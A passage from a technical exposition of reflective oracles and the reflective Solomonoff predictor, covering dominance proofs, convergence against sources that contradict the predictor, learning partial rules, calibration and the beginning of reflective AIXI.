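which is the forecast of a Bayesian mixture. The chance that a round succeeds is the denominator, which can be very small. If "fair coin" has weight 2^(−5), a history of 20 bits may take up to 2^25 rounds on average, or about 34 million. But the chance is never zero, so the predictor halts with probability 1 after every history and the oracle has nothing to complete. The predictor is therefore a member of the reflective class, and it dominates the class because its measure is the weighted sum itself.

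Fallenstein's first sampler could not redraw, because a bad oracle might have made it redraw forever. The 2015 predictor can redraw, because the newer oracle answers queries about a program even if that program would run forever with a different oracle.

### Weights that a program can only approximate from below

A comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that rejection sampling requires estimable weights, and Solomonoff's weights 2^(−K(ν)) are not estimable. A program can search for K(ν) by running all candidate descriptions in parallel. Whenever one halts, specifies ν and is shorter than any found so far, the estimate of K(ν) falls and the estimated weight rises. But an even shorter description may still be running, so the program can never determine whether the weight is final.

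Wyeth and colleagues note that this problem arises only if the weights sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, a program can keep raising its estimates of the weights until they add up to 0.999, and then no estimate can be more than 0.001 too low.

Suppose instead that the weights sum to 0.9. In each round, a program that draws a hypothesis with these weights has a 0.1 chance of getting stuck, waiting forever for the missing weight. The predictor cannot abandon a stuck draw because it cannot distinguish it from a slow one. The chance of acceptance may also shrink as the history grows. If that chance is 0.5 per round, the predictor eventually outputs a bit with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If it is 0.001, the probability of any output falls to about 0.01. The oracle would assign the missing probability to 0 and 1, but almost the whole forecast could then be arbitrary, and dominance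 would not be guaranteed.

The two kinds of weights differ only modestly in practice. Suppose estimable weights halve with each bit of a program's text, including the bits that mark where the text ends. The text can be a compressed description of another program plus instructions to unpack and run it. A hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description then needs about 20 extra bits to mark the end, plus a fixed number for the instructions. The 20 bits add about 14 to the bound on the predictor's total error. Still, Solomonoff induction uses the weights 2^(−K), and a construction that accepts all lower semicomputable weights covers the standard theory without such adjustments.

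### An explicit mixture

In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues write out the mixture with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) instead of sampling from it by rejection. For a sequence of bits, their forecast of the bit b after the history x is

Σ [w(ν) · ν(x) / ξᴼ(x)] · ν(b | x),

summed over the reflective class. The expression in square brackets is the posterior weight of ν. The denominator ξᴼ(x) is the probability that the completed predictor itself gives to the history, so the predictor appears in its own definition. Leike and colleagues argue that this is not circular because the denominator concerns a shorter history than the forecast does. After two bits, for example, it is the product of the completed forecasts for those two bits.

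They conclude that some program with access to the oracle samples from this mixture, so the mixture's completion belongs to the reflective class. They acknowledge in a footnote that the weights sum to less than 1, but call this unimportant. Their argument is brief, and they do not explain how the program finds its own completed probabilities. The commenter who objected to rejection sampling thought this construction would work with lower semicomputable weights once someone formalised it properly.

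### Dividing by the program's own completed probability

Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing details, starting with a problem in the ordinary Bayesian forecast. The forecast probability that the next bit is 1 is m(x1)/m(x), where m(x) is the weighted sum Σ w(ν) · ν(x). When the weights are lower semicomputable, a program's estimates of this probability can fall as well as rise, as they can for Solomonoff's forecasts. For example, if the estimate of m(x) rises from 0.20 to 0.40 while the estimate of m(x1) stays at 0.10, the estimated probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

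A program can sample from probabilities that it approximates from below, provided its estimates never fall. It picks a random point between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and assigns pieces of that interval to the possible outputs. When its estimate for a 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, it assigns another piece of length 0.1 to that output. Once it has enough digits to tell that the point lies in a piece assigned to some bit, it outputs that bit. If no piece ever covers the point, it runs forever. If the estimate for a 1 could fall, the program might already have output a 1 based on the higher estimate. It is therefore unclear whether any program with access to O samples from the ordinary forecast, and without such a program the oracle has nothing to complete.

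Wyeth and colleagues replace the denominator with one that a program can estimate to any precision. Their program, Q, takes a history x and does the following.

1. It obtains its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible.
2. It estimates ξᴼ(x), the probability that its own completion gives to x, by binary search with the oracle.
3. For each possible next bit b, it approximates Σ w(ν) · ν(xb) / ξᴼ(x) from below.
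4. It samples a bit with these probabilities by assigning pieces of the interval.

The reflective predictor ξᴼ is the completion of Q. In step 3, Q can use the oracle to compute ν(xb) and ξᴼ(x) to any precision. Only the weights remain uncertain, and they appear only in the numerator, so Q can make estimates that never fall.

### The proof of dominance

Let Q(b | x) be the probability that Q itself outputs b after x, before completion. Completion never makes an output less likely, so for every history x and every bit b,

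ξᴼ(xb) = ξᴼ(x) · ξᴼ(b | x)

≥ ξᴼ(x) · Q(b | x)

= ξᴼ(x) · Σ w(ν) · ν(xb) / ξᴼ(x)

= Σ w(ν) · ν(xb).

Every term of the last sum is at least zero, so ξᴼ(xb) ≥ w(ν) · ν(xb) for each ν in the class. The proof works because the factor ξᴼ(x) cancels the denominator that Q uses.

Q can sample from the probabilities in step 3 only if they add up to at most 1. Because ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x) for every measure in the class, these probabilities sum to Σ w(ν) · ν(x) / ξᴼ(x), which is at most 1 as long as ξᴼ(x) is at least Σ w(ν) · ν(x). This condition holds at the empty history, where ξᴼ is 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, and the inequality above extends it to longer histories one bit at a time. The denominator is never zero, because the fair coin belongs to the class and gives every string positive probability.

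Wyeth and colleagues prove their theorem for policies, where the output is an action, and Kusum states it for bit sequences with the weights 2^(−K(ν)). In Kusum's version each measure counts once, even though many programs have the same completion. A program can confirm that two completions differ by finding a string to which they give different probabilities, but no general procedure can confirm that two completions are equal. The program therefore counts a group of completions only after confirming that they all differ from one another, and its estimate of the weighted sum still approaches the true value from below.

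### Why Q can refer to itself

Q queries the oracle about itself but never runs itself, so it avoids an endless chain of nested simulations. For a history of n bits, the denominator is a product of n completed forecasts, each made after fewer than n bits, so it does not depend on the bit Q is about to output.

The numerator does depend on that bit. Since ξᴼ belongs to the reflective class, it is one of the hypotheses in the sum. To evaluate ξᴼ, Q has to query the oracle about its own next output. The contrary program makes the same kind of query, and the oracle has a consistent answer here too.

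Suppose ξᴼ has weight 0.1 in its own sum. Its posterior weight is 0.1 · ξᴼ(x) / ξᴼ(x), which is 0.1 after every history. Suppose further that, after some history, the other hypotheses contribute 0.54 to the probability of a 1 and 0.27 to the probability of a 0. If the completed probability of a 1 is q, Q outputs a 1 with probability 0.54 + 0.1q and a 0 with probability 0.27 + 0.1(1 − q). The remaining 0.09 is the probability that Q gets stuck. Completion may not make either output less likely, so we need

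0.54 + 0.1q ≤ q and 0.27 + 0.1(1 − q) ≤ 1 − q.

The first inequality holds when q is at least 0.6, and the second when q is at most 0.7, so any value from 0.6 to 0.7 is consistent with Q's behaviour. The general existence theorem ensures that a reflective oracle can give such answers about Q and all other programs at once.

### How the predictor differs from the mixture

If the weights sum to 1, Q never gets stuck, and ξᴼ is the Bayesian mixture m. If they sum to less than 1, ξᴼ dominates m but need not be proportional to it. In the example, the other hypotheses make a 1 twice as likely as a 0. Solomonoff's normalisation handles missing probability by scaling both probabilities up by the same factor, which would make q equal to 2/3. The oracle may set q to 0.6 or 0.7 instead. Wyeth and colleagues note that completion by the oracle resembles normalisation but may not preserve such ratios.

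However, the two differ by at most a constant factor. The predictor ξᴼ gives every string at least as much probability as m does. Because ξᴼ is itself a term in the sum, m gives every string at least w(ξᴼ) times the probability that ξᴼ gives it. For example, if w(ξᴼ) is 0.1, ξᴼ(x) is always between one and ten times m(x), however long x is.

ξᴼ gives every string positive probability, so its forecasts are defined after every history, and other hypotheses can query them like those of any member of the class. The reflective class therefore contains sources that use the predictor's forecast to choose each bit, including one designed to always output the bit to which the predictor gives lower probability.

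## Convergence of the predictor, even when the world acts against its forecasts

The reflective predictor ξᴼ dominates the reflective class, so the error bound of Solomonoff induction applies to every source μ in the class:

Σₜ E[2(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where ξₜ is now the reflective predictor's probability that bit t is a 1. The forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities almost surely, meaning with probability 1 over the sequences that μ produces.

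Meulemans and colleagues state a stronger form of this convergence, using a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. This form covers every event in the infinite future, such as "the next thousand bits contain more ones than zeros" or "ones keep appearing forever". After a long enough history, the predictor's probability and the true probability differ by less than any chosen margin, for all such events at once. The weights 2^(−K) affect the size of the bound, but simpler, computable weights would also give convergence, so the 2015 predictor based on rejection sampling converges too.

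The theorem has the same form as in the standard theory, but it also covers sources that call the predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues had suggested this use of the oracle in *Reflective Oracles*, to model a predictor embedded in the environment it predicts. The hardest case is a source that uses the forecasts to make them fail.

### A source that contradicts the predictor

In the talk that accompanied their 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues described a source that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns lower probability. Its program contains the text of the predictor's program Q. After each history x, it queries the oracle on whether Q's completed probability of a 1 is above or below 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if it is "below". The program always halts, so the source belongs to the reflective class and the bound applies to it.

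Any forecast other than exactly 1/2 differs from the true probability by more than 1/2. If the forecast probability of a 1 is 0.7, the oracle must answer "above" and the source prints a 0, so the true probability was 0 and the error is 0.7. If the forecast is 0.2, the source prints a 1 with certainty and the error is 0.8.

Each such miss adds more than 2 · (1/2)² = 1/2 to a total that cannot exceed K ln 2, where K is the description length of the source. The expected number of misses over the infinite future is therefore at most 2K ln 2, or about 139 for a source with a 100-bit description. Because this expectation is finite, the number of misses is finite with probability 1, and after the last miss every forecast is exactly 1/2.

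When the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the source's bit random too. The predictor cannot determine the answer in advance, because the source makes its own call to the oracle and each call uses fresh randomness. The source's probability of a 1 need not be exactly 1/2 at every such step, but it must converge to 1/2 because the forecasts converge to that probability.

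### How the forecasts reach one half

A small example, worked from the definitions, shows how the oracle and the predictor settle on these values. Suppose that after some history the contrary source has a posterior weight of 0.5, and that the other hypotheses together forecast a 1 with probability 0.6. If s is the source's own probability of a 1, the mixture's forecast is

0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5s = 0.3 + 0.5s.

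If the forecast were above 1/2, the source would print a 0, so s would be 0 and the forecast 0.3, which is not above 1/2. If the forecast were below 1/2, s would be 1 and the forecast 0.8, which is not below 1/2. The only consistent forecast is 1/2, which requires s = 0.4. The oracle therefore answers "above" with probability 0.6, and the source, which does the opposite, prints a 1 with probability 0.4.

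The forecast is still off by 0.1 at this step, because the other hypotheses raise it and the oracle has to offset them through the source. The offset shrinks as the source gains weight. With a weight of 0.9, s would be about 0.489.

Now suppose the source's weight is only 0.01. The other hypotheses contribute 0.99 · 0.6 = 0.594 to the probability of a 1, so the forecast is above 1/2 for every value of s. The oracle therefore answers "above" with certainty, which makes s equal to 0 and the forecast equal to 0.594. The source prints a 0. It gave this bit probability 1 and the mixture gave it 0.406, so the source's weight rises to 0.01/0.406, or about 0.025.

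If the other hypotheses go on forecasting 0.6, the next steps are as follows.

| Step | Source's weight | Source's probability of a 1 | Forecast | Bit printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.594 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.585 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.518 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.247 | 0.5 | random |

The forecast can be exactly 1/2 once the source's weight reaches 1/6, which happens after four misses. More misses may follow. If the random bit at step 5 is a 1, which was unlikely under the source, the source's weight drops to about 0.14. This is below 1/6, so the next forecast is about 0.516 and the source prints another 0. In a full mixture, the other hypotheses would also change their forecasts as the data came in.

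Every miss more than doubles the source's weight, because the source assigned the printed bit probability 1 and the predictor assigned it less than 1/2. The weight starts at 2^(−K) and, by dominance, can never exceed 1. At the other steps it may rise or fall, but on average its logarithm does not fall, since relative entropy is never negative. The expected number of misses is therefore at most K. For the 100-bit source, this lowers the bound from 139 to 100. The first bound was looser because it used squared errors, and converting relative entropy to squared errors with Pinsker's inequality loses some of it.

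The predictor never becomes certain that the source is contradicting it, because the fair-coin hypothesis also forecasts 1/2 at every step. Once all the predictor's forecasts are exactly 1/2, each new bit multiplies the fair coin's weight by (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, so this weight stays at whatever positive value it had. The contrary source and the fair coin both remain possible explanations forever, but this does not harm the forecasts, because by then the two hypotheses agree almost perfectly about the future.

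### Other ways to react to a forecast

The value 1/2 comes from the source's rule, so a different rule can lead to a different forecast. Suppose the source prints a 0 when the predictor's probability of a 1 is above 0.3, and a 1 when it is below. The forecasts then end up at exactly 0.3. The source's weight grows by a factor of at least 1/0.7 with each miss, so a 100-bit source of this kind causes at most about 194 misses in expectation.

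A source can also react gradually, for instance by printing a 1 with probability 1 minus the forecast. If the forecast is 0.6, the true probability is 0.4, and the miss is 0.2. The forecasts again converge to 1/2, but they may never equal it. A forecast at least 0.1 away from 1/2 misses by at least 0.2 and adds at least 0.08 to the total. For a 100-bit source, the expected number of such forecasts is therefore at most 866.

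Kusum proves that any source whose probabilities a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. The description length of such a source is at most the length of that program plus a constant that is the same for all these sources. A source that reacts to the forecasts in a simple way therefore adds few bits to the constant, even though the predictor is complicated.

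The gradual source is of this kind, but the contrary source is not. A program that only receives approximations of a forecast can never confirm that the forecast is exactly 1/2, so if it waited to determine which bit was less likely, it would wait forever in a tie. The contrary source avoids this by making a single oracle query, which always returns an answer.

Some rules allow more than one correct forecast. Suppose the source prints the bit to which the predictor gives *more* probability, much as a forecast of a bank run may set off the run. With a weight of 0.5 on this source and the other hypotheses at 0.6, the forecast is again 0.3 + 0.5s, but three values are now consistent:

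- If s is 1, the forecast is 0.8, and the source prints a 1 as the rule requires.
- If s is 0, the forecast is 0.3, and the source prints a 0.
- If s is 0.4, the forecast is 1/2, and the oracle may randomise.

Which of these happens depends on the oracle. The theorem guarantees that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, but here those probabilities depend on the forecasts, and the theorem does not determine which consistent pair of forecasts and probabilities arises.

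The guarantee also covers a predictor that the source does not respond to. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a single reflective oracle supports predictors with different prior weights. Suppose two of them receive the same sequence, and the source acts against the forecasts of only the first. The first predictor's forecasts are eventually exactly 1/2. The second dominates the same class, so its forecasts converge to the source's true probabilities, and therefore also to 1/2. They may never equal 1/2 exactly, because the oracle adjusts the source to balance the first predictor's hypotheses, not the second's.

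### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only sources in the reflective class, and a small change to the contrary source puts it outside that class. Suppose a source prints the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, and always prints 0 when the forecast is exactly 1/2. This rule defines a single infinite sequence, and the predictor gives each of its bits a probability of at most 1/2. As with the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, dominance implies that no source in the class prints such a sequence.

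No program with access to the oracle can follow this rule, because no program can determine that a forecast is exactly 1/2. The reflective predictor therefore withstands adversaries that share its oracle and must accept a random answer in a tie. An adversary that could compare forecasts exactly would still defeat it at every step.

Convergence also holds only almost surely. A fair coin could come up 1 forever, and the forecasts would then approach 1 while the true probability stayed at 1/2. The theorem allows this because the sequence has probability zero.

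The guarantee is on-policy, meaning that it covers only the histories that actually occur. Suppose a source flips a coin for its first bit, then alternates zeros and ones if the bit was a 1, and contradicts the predictor if it was a 0. If the first bit is a 1, the predictor learns the alternation, but its forecasts for histories that begin with a 0 may remain poor. This does not matter for a pure predictor, but an agent has to compare actions that it never takes. Leike and colleagues note that agents cannot learn about the parts of an unknown environment that they do not interact with.

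The bound is proportional to the description length of the source, so a contrary source with a 1,000-bit description may cause ten times as many misses as one with a 100-bit description. If several programs have the same source as their completion, Meulemans and colleagues add up their weights, so the bound is never larger than the bound for the shortest program alone. The misses may also come late. A source that prints a million ones before contradicting the predictor has a description only slightly longer than that of a source that contradicts it from the start, but its first contradiction comes when the predictor is almost certain of another 1.

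Fallenstein and colleagues remarked in their talk that someone could act against a real predictor's forecasts, as the contrary source does with this one. Real predictors have no reflective oracle, and they cannot in general compute what another predictor will forecast. The speakers concluded that real predictors will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including the outputs of other predictors' programs.

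## Learning partial patterns and staying calibrated

The convergence theorem covers a source only if the reflective class contains a complete description of it, but many patterns concern only part of the data. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, such as

11 00 00 11 11 00 …

The odd bits can be anything. If they come from coin flips, a short program describes the whole source and the theorem applies. If they follow no computable rule, and the reflective class has no source for them either, the theorem guarantees nothing about any bit, including the even ones, whose pattern a person would quickly learn.

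Classification has the same structure. The data might alternate between images of characters and their labels, where a simple rule links each label to its image but the images themselves have no simple description. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex. An error bound based on the description length of the whole source would therefore be too large to be useful.

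### How the ordinary predictor can fail

The ordinary Solomonoff predictor ξ can fail to learn the repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that always obeys the rule, but the probability that ξ assigns to the correct bit at even positions does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence stops.

They start by using ξ's own values to build a finite string z.

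1. Choose a number n, start with z empty, and run a program that approximates ξ from below.
2. Whenever the approximation shows that ξ gives z0 or z1 a probability above 2^(−n), extend z with the other bit.
3. Continue for as long as such extensions turn up.

Each extension leaves more than 2^(−n) of the probability on the branch not taken, so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last one, ξ gives z0 and z1 at most 2^(−n) each. But ξ(z) is much larger, because a short program can carry out these steps, print z and then search forever for another extension. Suppose n is 40 and this program has 30 bits. Then ξ(z) is at least 2^(−30), while z0 and z1 together have at most 2^(−39). After z, the predictor therefore gives a probability of at most 2^(−9), or about 0.2 per cent, that there is a next bit. A larger n makes this probability smaller, because specifying it adds only a few bits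 to the program.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, choosing each n large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings. Then they write every bit twice. Any program that prints z and then gets stuck has a slightly longer counterpart that prints each bit of z twice, except the last, which it prints once before getting stuck. At infinitely many even positions, these counterparts account for at least a fixed fraction of ξ's remaining probability, so the forecast for the correct bit falls short of 1 by at least that fraction. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the counterexample works for some versions of the universal semimeasure but not for all.

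The failure is mild, because the probability of the correct bit never drops below some positive constant. Solomonoff's normalised forecast, ξ(x1)/(ξ(x0) + ξ(x1)), removes the failure. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns every computable rule that makes infinitely many predictions about a sequence's bits, all of them correct.

The proof compares programs that print the history and then the wrong bit with programs that print the history and then the correct bit. A program that prints the wrong bit breaks the rule at a definite place, so together with the rule it describes one finite string, including where that string ends. A program that continues correctly need not specify an end point. As the history grows, the share of the probability on programs that print the wrong bit goes to zero.

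For this last step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished theorem they knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof of it. Their own proof uses a two-player game and also gives rates of convergence. For a rule with a k-bit program, the sum of the squared errors is at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. For classifiers that run within a fixed time limit, the bound is only polynomial in k. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, although very slowly, even if every label is 0.

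### A rival that copies the predictor

The reflective predictor ξᴼ also learns such rules, with an error bound linear in the length of the rule. Kusum proves this by comparing ξᴼ with another hypothesis. In the example of repeated bits, this hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the correct bit at even positions. At odd positions, where the rule makes no prediction, it uses the same probabilities as ξᴼ. A program can compute the hypothesis's probabilities from those of ξᴼ, so the hypothesis belongs to the reflective class and ξᴼ dominates it.

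The idea of copying the predictor predates this proof. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls noticing in November 2015 that a hypothesis with access to the overall forecast can avoid being judged on a given day by copying it. A sleeping expert is a forecaster that makes predictions only at some steps. In *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth later proved bounds for the reflective predictor against a finite series of such experts, each predicting one stretch of the sequence.

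The rival and the predictor give the odd bits the same probabilities, so only the even bits affect the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the history. If the predictor gives the first three correct even bits probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the rival is ahead by a factor of 1/(0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9), or about 2.8. By dominance, this factor can never exceed 2^(K + C), where K is the description length of the rule and C is a constant that is the same for all rules. Writing pₜ for the probability that the predictor gives to the correct bit, we get

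Σ ln(1/pₜ) ≤ (K + C) ln 2, summed over the even positions.

The error 1 − pₜ is never larger than ln(1/pₜ), so the sum of the errors has the same bound. If K + C is 100, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and its errors on even bits add up to at most 69.3 over the infinite sequence. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised predictor satisfies a bound of this kind. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that it does not, by finding sums that grow without limit.

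The argument fails for the ordinary predictor because the rival would have to copy forecasts that are only limit-computable. Such a rival need not be lower semicomputable, so it may lie outside the class that ξ dominates.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov mention another remedy for classification, a universal predictor that treats the inputs as given, much as AIXI's environments treat actions. Its total error on the labels has a constant bound. However, its designer must specify which parts of the data are inputs and which are labels, whereas the reflective predictor can learn a rule about any computable selection of positions.

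The predictor still learns the even bits at the same rate when the odd bits come from an adversary outside the reflective class, such as the one in the previous section that can detect exact ties.

### Rules that only limit the probabilities

Partial knowledge can also be a range of probabilities. Suppose a sensor reports the bit it measures, but one time in five it reports a coin flip instead. Whatever the sensor is measuring, the next reported bit is a 1 with probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

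*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a similar sensor as an example of an incomplete model. An incomplete model is a set of sources that contains every mixture of its members but assigns no probabilities to them. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models, under mild technical conditions, some forecaster converges to every model in the collection that the true source satisfies. This forecaster sets prices in a prediction market so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit. Some gamblers place bets that would be profitable if the forecasts kept violating a model that the true source satisfies.

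Kusum considers only models that put computable limits on the next bit's probability, but shows that the reflective predictor itself converges to them, and gives a rate. Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper limits on the probability of a 1 after the history x. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast for bit t to this interval, or zero if the forecast lies inside it. For every source μ that respects the limits,

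E[Σₜ 2dₜ²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2,

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program that computes both limits, and C is a constant that depends only on the predictor and the way of encoding programs. The source μ need not belong to the reflective class, and its own complexity does not appear in the bound.

The rival in this proof uses the predictor's forecasts but moves any that fall outside the interval to the nearest limit. Suppose the limits are 0.6 and 0.8 and the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 that the next bit is a 1, so the rival gives 0.6. If the bit is a 1, the rival's probability for the history grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 relative to the predictor's. If the bit is a 0, the factor is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

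The worst case for the rival is a true probability of exactly 0.6. Its average gain, measured by the logarithm of the factor, is then

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201.

If the true probability were 0.75, the average gain would be about 0.081. In general, the average gain is at least 2dₜ² by Pinsker's inequality, which is 0.02 here. By dominance, the total gain can't exceed (K(l, u) + C) ln 2 on any sequence, so the expected sum of the 2dₜ² terms can't exceed that bound either.

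As with the earlier bounds on squared errors, this also limits how often large misses occur. The expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than ε is at most

(K(l, u) + C) ln 2 / (2ε²).

If K(l, u) + C is 100, the predictor is expected to miss the interval by more than 0.1 at most 3,466 times. The distance dₜ also converges to zero almost surely.

A deterministic rule is the special case in which both limits equal the predicted bit where the rule makes a prediction, and are 0 and 1 where it makes none. The forecasts then converge for every sequence that obeys the rule, without even a probability-zero set of exceptions, because μ can be the source that prints that sequence.

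A random rule sets both limits to the same probability. If each even bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9, the forecast for a repetition converges to 0.9 almost surely, regardless of how the odd bits are generated. Lattimore and colleagues had left open whether the normalised Solomonoff predictor learns random rules. Kusum answers this question for the reflective predictor, but not for the ordinary one.

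The theorem requires a program that determines when the rule makes no prediction. For the sequence of halting programs described earlier, a rule could run the nth program and predict a 1 if it halts. This rule is never wrong, but it runs forever whenever the program does, so a rival that waited for its prediction would never get to copy the predictor's forecast. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their own theorem is false for such rules, and Kusum's theorem does not cover them.

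Kusum also extends the interval theorem to events in the next m bits, such as "at least one of the next ten bits is a 1". The rival now adjusts the probabilities of a whole block of m bits at once. One rival can only handle blocks that do not overlap, so the proof uses m rivals whose blocks start at different positions. The bound becomes

m · (K + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + C) ln 2,

where K now counts the bits needed to specify m, the events and the limits. With m = 10 and K + C = 100, this is about 721, compared with 69.3 for a single bit.

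### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A Bayesian predictor's prior assigns probability 1 to the predictor being calibrated. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor satisfies a form of calibration on every sequence, including those that no source in the class could have produced.

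The proof turns a failure of calibration into a profitable betting strategy. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the predictor at the odds its forecasts imply. If the forecast probability of a 1 is p, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + y · w(p) · (b − p),

where b is the next bit and y is a fixed number between −1/2 and 1/2. A positive y bets on 1 and a negative y bets on 0. The weight w(p), between 0 and 1, lets the gambler bet only when the forecast is in a chosen range.

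This strategy corresponds to a rival hypothesis. Multiplying the predictor's probability for each possible next bit by the gambler's factor for that bit gives two probabilities that add up to 1. A program can compute them from the forecasts, so the rival belongs to the reflective class. The gambler's money after any history equals the rival's probability for that history divided by the predictor's. Dominance puts a fixed limit on this ratio, and therefore on the gambler's winnings.

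Suppose the predictor always forecasts 0.6, but 70 per cent of the bits are ones. With y = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.04 at each 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.94 at each 0. The logarithm of the money rises on average by

0.7 ln 1.04 + 0.3 ln 0.94 ≈ 0.0089 per step.

If the limit on the ratio is 2^100, the gambler would reach it after about 7,800 steps, so the predictor can't keep making this error for longer than that.

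For the general case, let S be the weighted sum of the differences b − p over the first n steps, and let W be the sum of the weights. Since ln(1 + v) is at least v − v² when v is between −1/2 and 1/2, the limit on the gambler's winnings implies

S/W ≤ A/(yW) + y

for every positive y, where A is the logarithm of the limit for that y. If W grows without limit, the first term on the right goes to zero. Because y can be as small as we like, S/W cannot stay above any positive number. The same argument with negative y shows that it cannot stay below any negative number, so the weighted average error converges to zero.

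This guarantee requires W to grow without limit. If the predictor makes only five forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, about two thirds of the corresponding bits need not be ones. But if such forecasts keep accumulating weight, the weighted proportion of ones eventually comes arbitrarily close to the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. The proportion may drift within that interval forever, since the forecasts may drift too.

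The weights also have to be computable from the forecast. A weight that jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.6 is not computable, because a program cannot detect when the forecast equals exactly 0.6. Kusum therefore uses weights that rise gradually from 0 to 1 just inside the edges of the range.

This restriction matters for the adversary that prints the less likely bit and prints 0 in exact ties. Suppose the forecasts were above 0.6 infinitely often. If a weight rises from 0 at a forecast of 0.55 to 1 at 0.6, its total would then grow without limit, so at least about 55 per cent of the weighted bits would have to be ones in the long run. But none of them are, because the adversary prints 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2. The forecasts can therefore exceed 0.6 only finitely often, and the same argument works for any other distance from 1/2, on either side. So the forecasts converge to 1/2,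 and half of the bits are ones in the long run.

The predictor is calibrated on this sequence even though it never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2. If a sharp test separated forecasts of at least 1/2 from lower ones, the actual bits would be all zeros in one group and all ones in the other. The theorem does not rule this out, because the test's weights jump at 1/2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves related results for logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can determine whether the statements are true. In general, a logical inductor's weighted average error is only guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to zero again and again. The proof that it converges to zero requires the answers to earlier questions to be available before the next forecast. The reflective predictor always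 has this feedback, because it receives each bit before it forecasts the next one.

### A predictor whose forecasts encode the whole class

The interval theorem and the calibration theorem both rely on every hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts belonging to the reflective class. The converse would be that every hypothesis in the class is computable from the forecasts. Kusum says that a predictor with both properties "presents" its class. With access to such a predictor's forecasts after any history and to any precision, one could compute any reflective hypothesis without calling the oracle.

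Dominance alone does not guarantee this for probability measures in general. Given any predictor that assigns every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs another measure that stays within a factor of two of it on every string but is not computable from the predictor's forecasts. The construction changes the forecasts only after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After the nth of these, it halves or doubles the odds of a 1, depending on the nth bit of a sequence that no program can compute from the original forecasts. Any data sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the changes never compound.

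Kusum then uses the same histories to build a predictor that does present the reflective class. A program can list every pair of an oracle program and a history. If the completed probability of a 1 for the nth pair is q, the new predictor's forecast after the nth special history is

1/3 + q/3.

After every other history, it copies ξᴼ. Its forecasts encode every probability that any hypothesis in the class assigns. For example, a probability of 0.42 becomes a forecast of about 0.473, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.42.

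The new predictor is a member of the class, because a program with access to the oracle can compute all its forecasts. It also dominates the class. Along any sequence, it differs from ξᴼ in at most one forecast, and that forecast gives each bit a probability of at least 1/3, so the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξᴼ does. Reading the table, however, requires forecasts for histories that mostly never occur, because the actual data passes through at most one of them.

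This predictor lets us define description lengths without referring to oracle programs. The shortest program that computes a hypothesis from the predictor's forecasts is as long, up to a constant, as the shortest oracle program for that hypothesis. Any other dominant predictor that presents the same class gives the same description lengths, up to a constant.

Kusum leaves open whether the standard reflective predictor ξᴼ also presents the class. We do not even know whether any dominant member of the class fails to present it, because the measure in Kusum's earlier counterexample may lie outside the reflective class.

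## How reflective AIXI chooses an action

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective AIXI by analogy with the reflective predictor and AIXI. It forecasts percepts much as the reflective predictor forecasts bits, and it plans ahead as AIXI does. Choosing an action requires one more idea, because a program cannot always tell which of two actions is better.

### Actions as inputs

Because an environment does not predict the agent's actions, the probability that an environment ν gives to a series of percepts is a product with one factor per percept:

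ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given.

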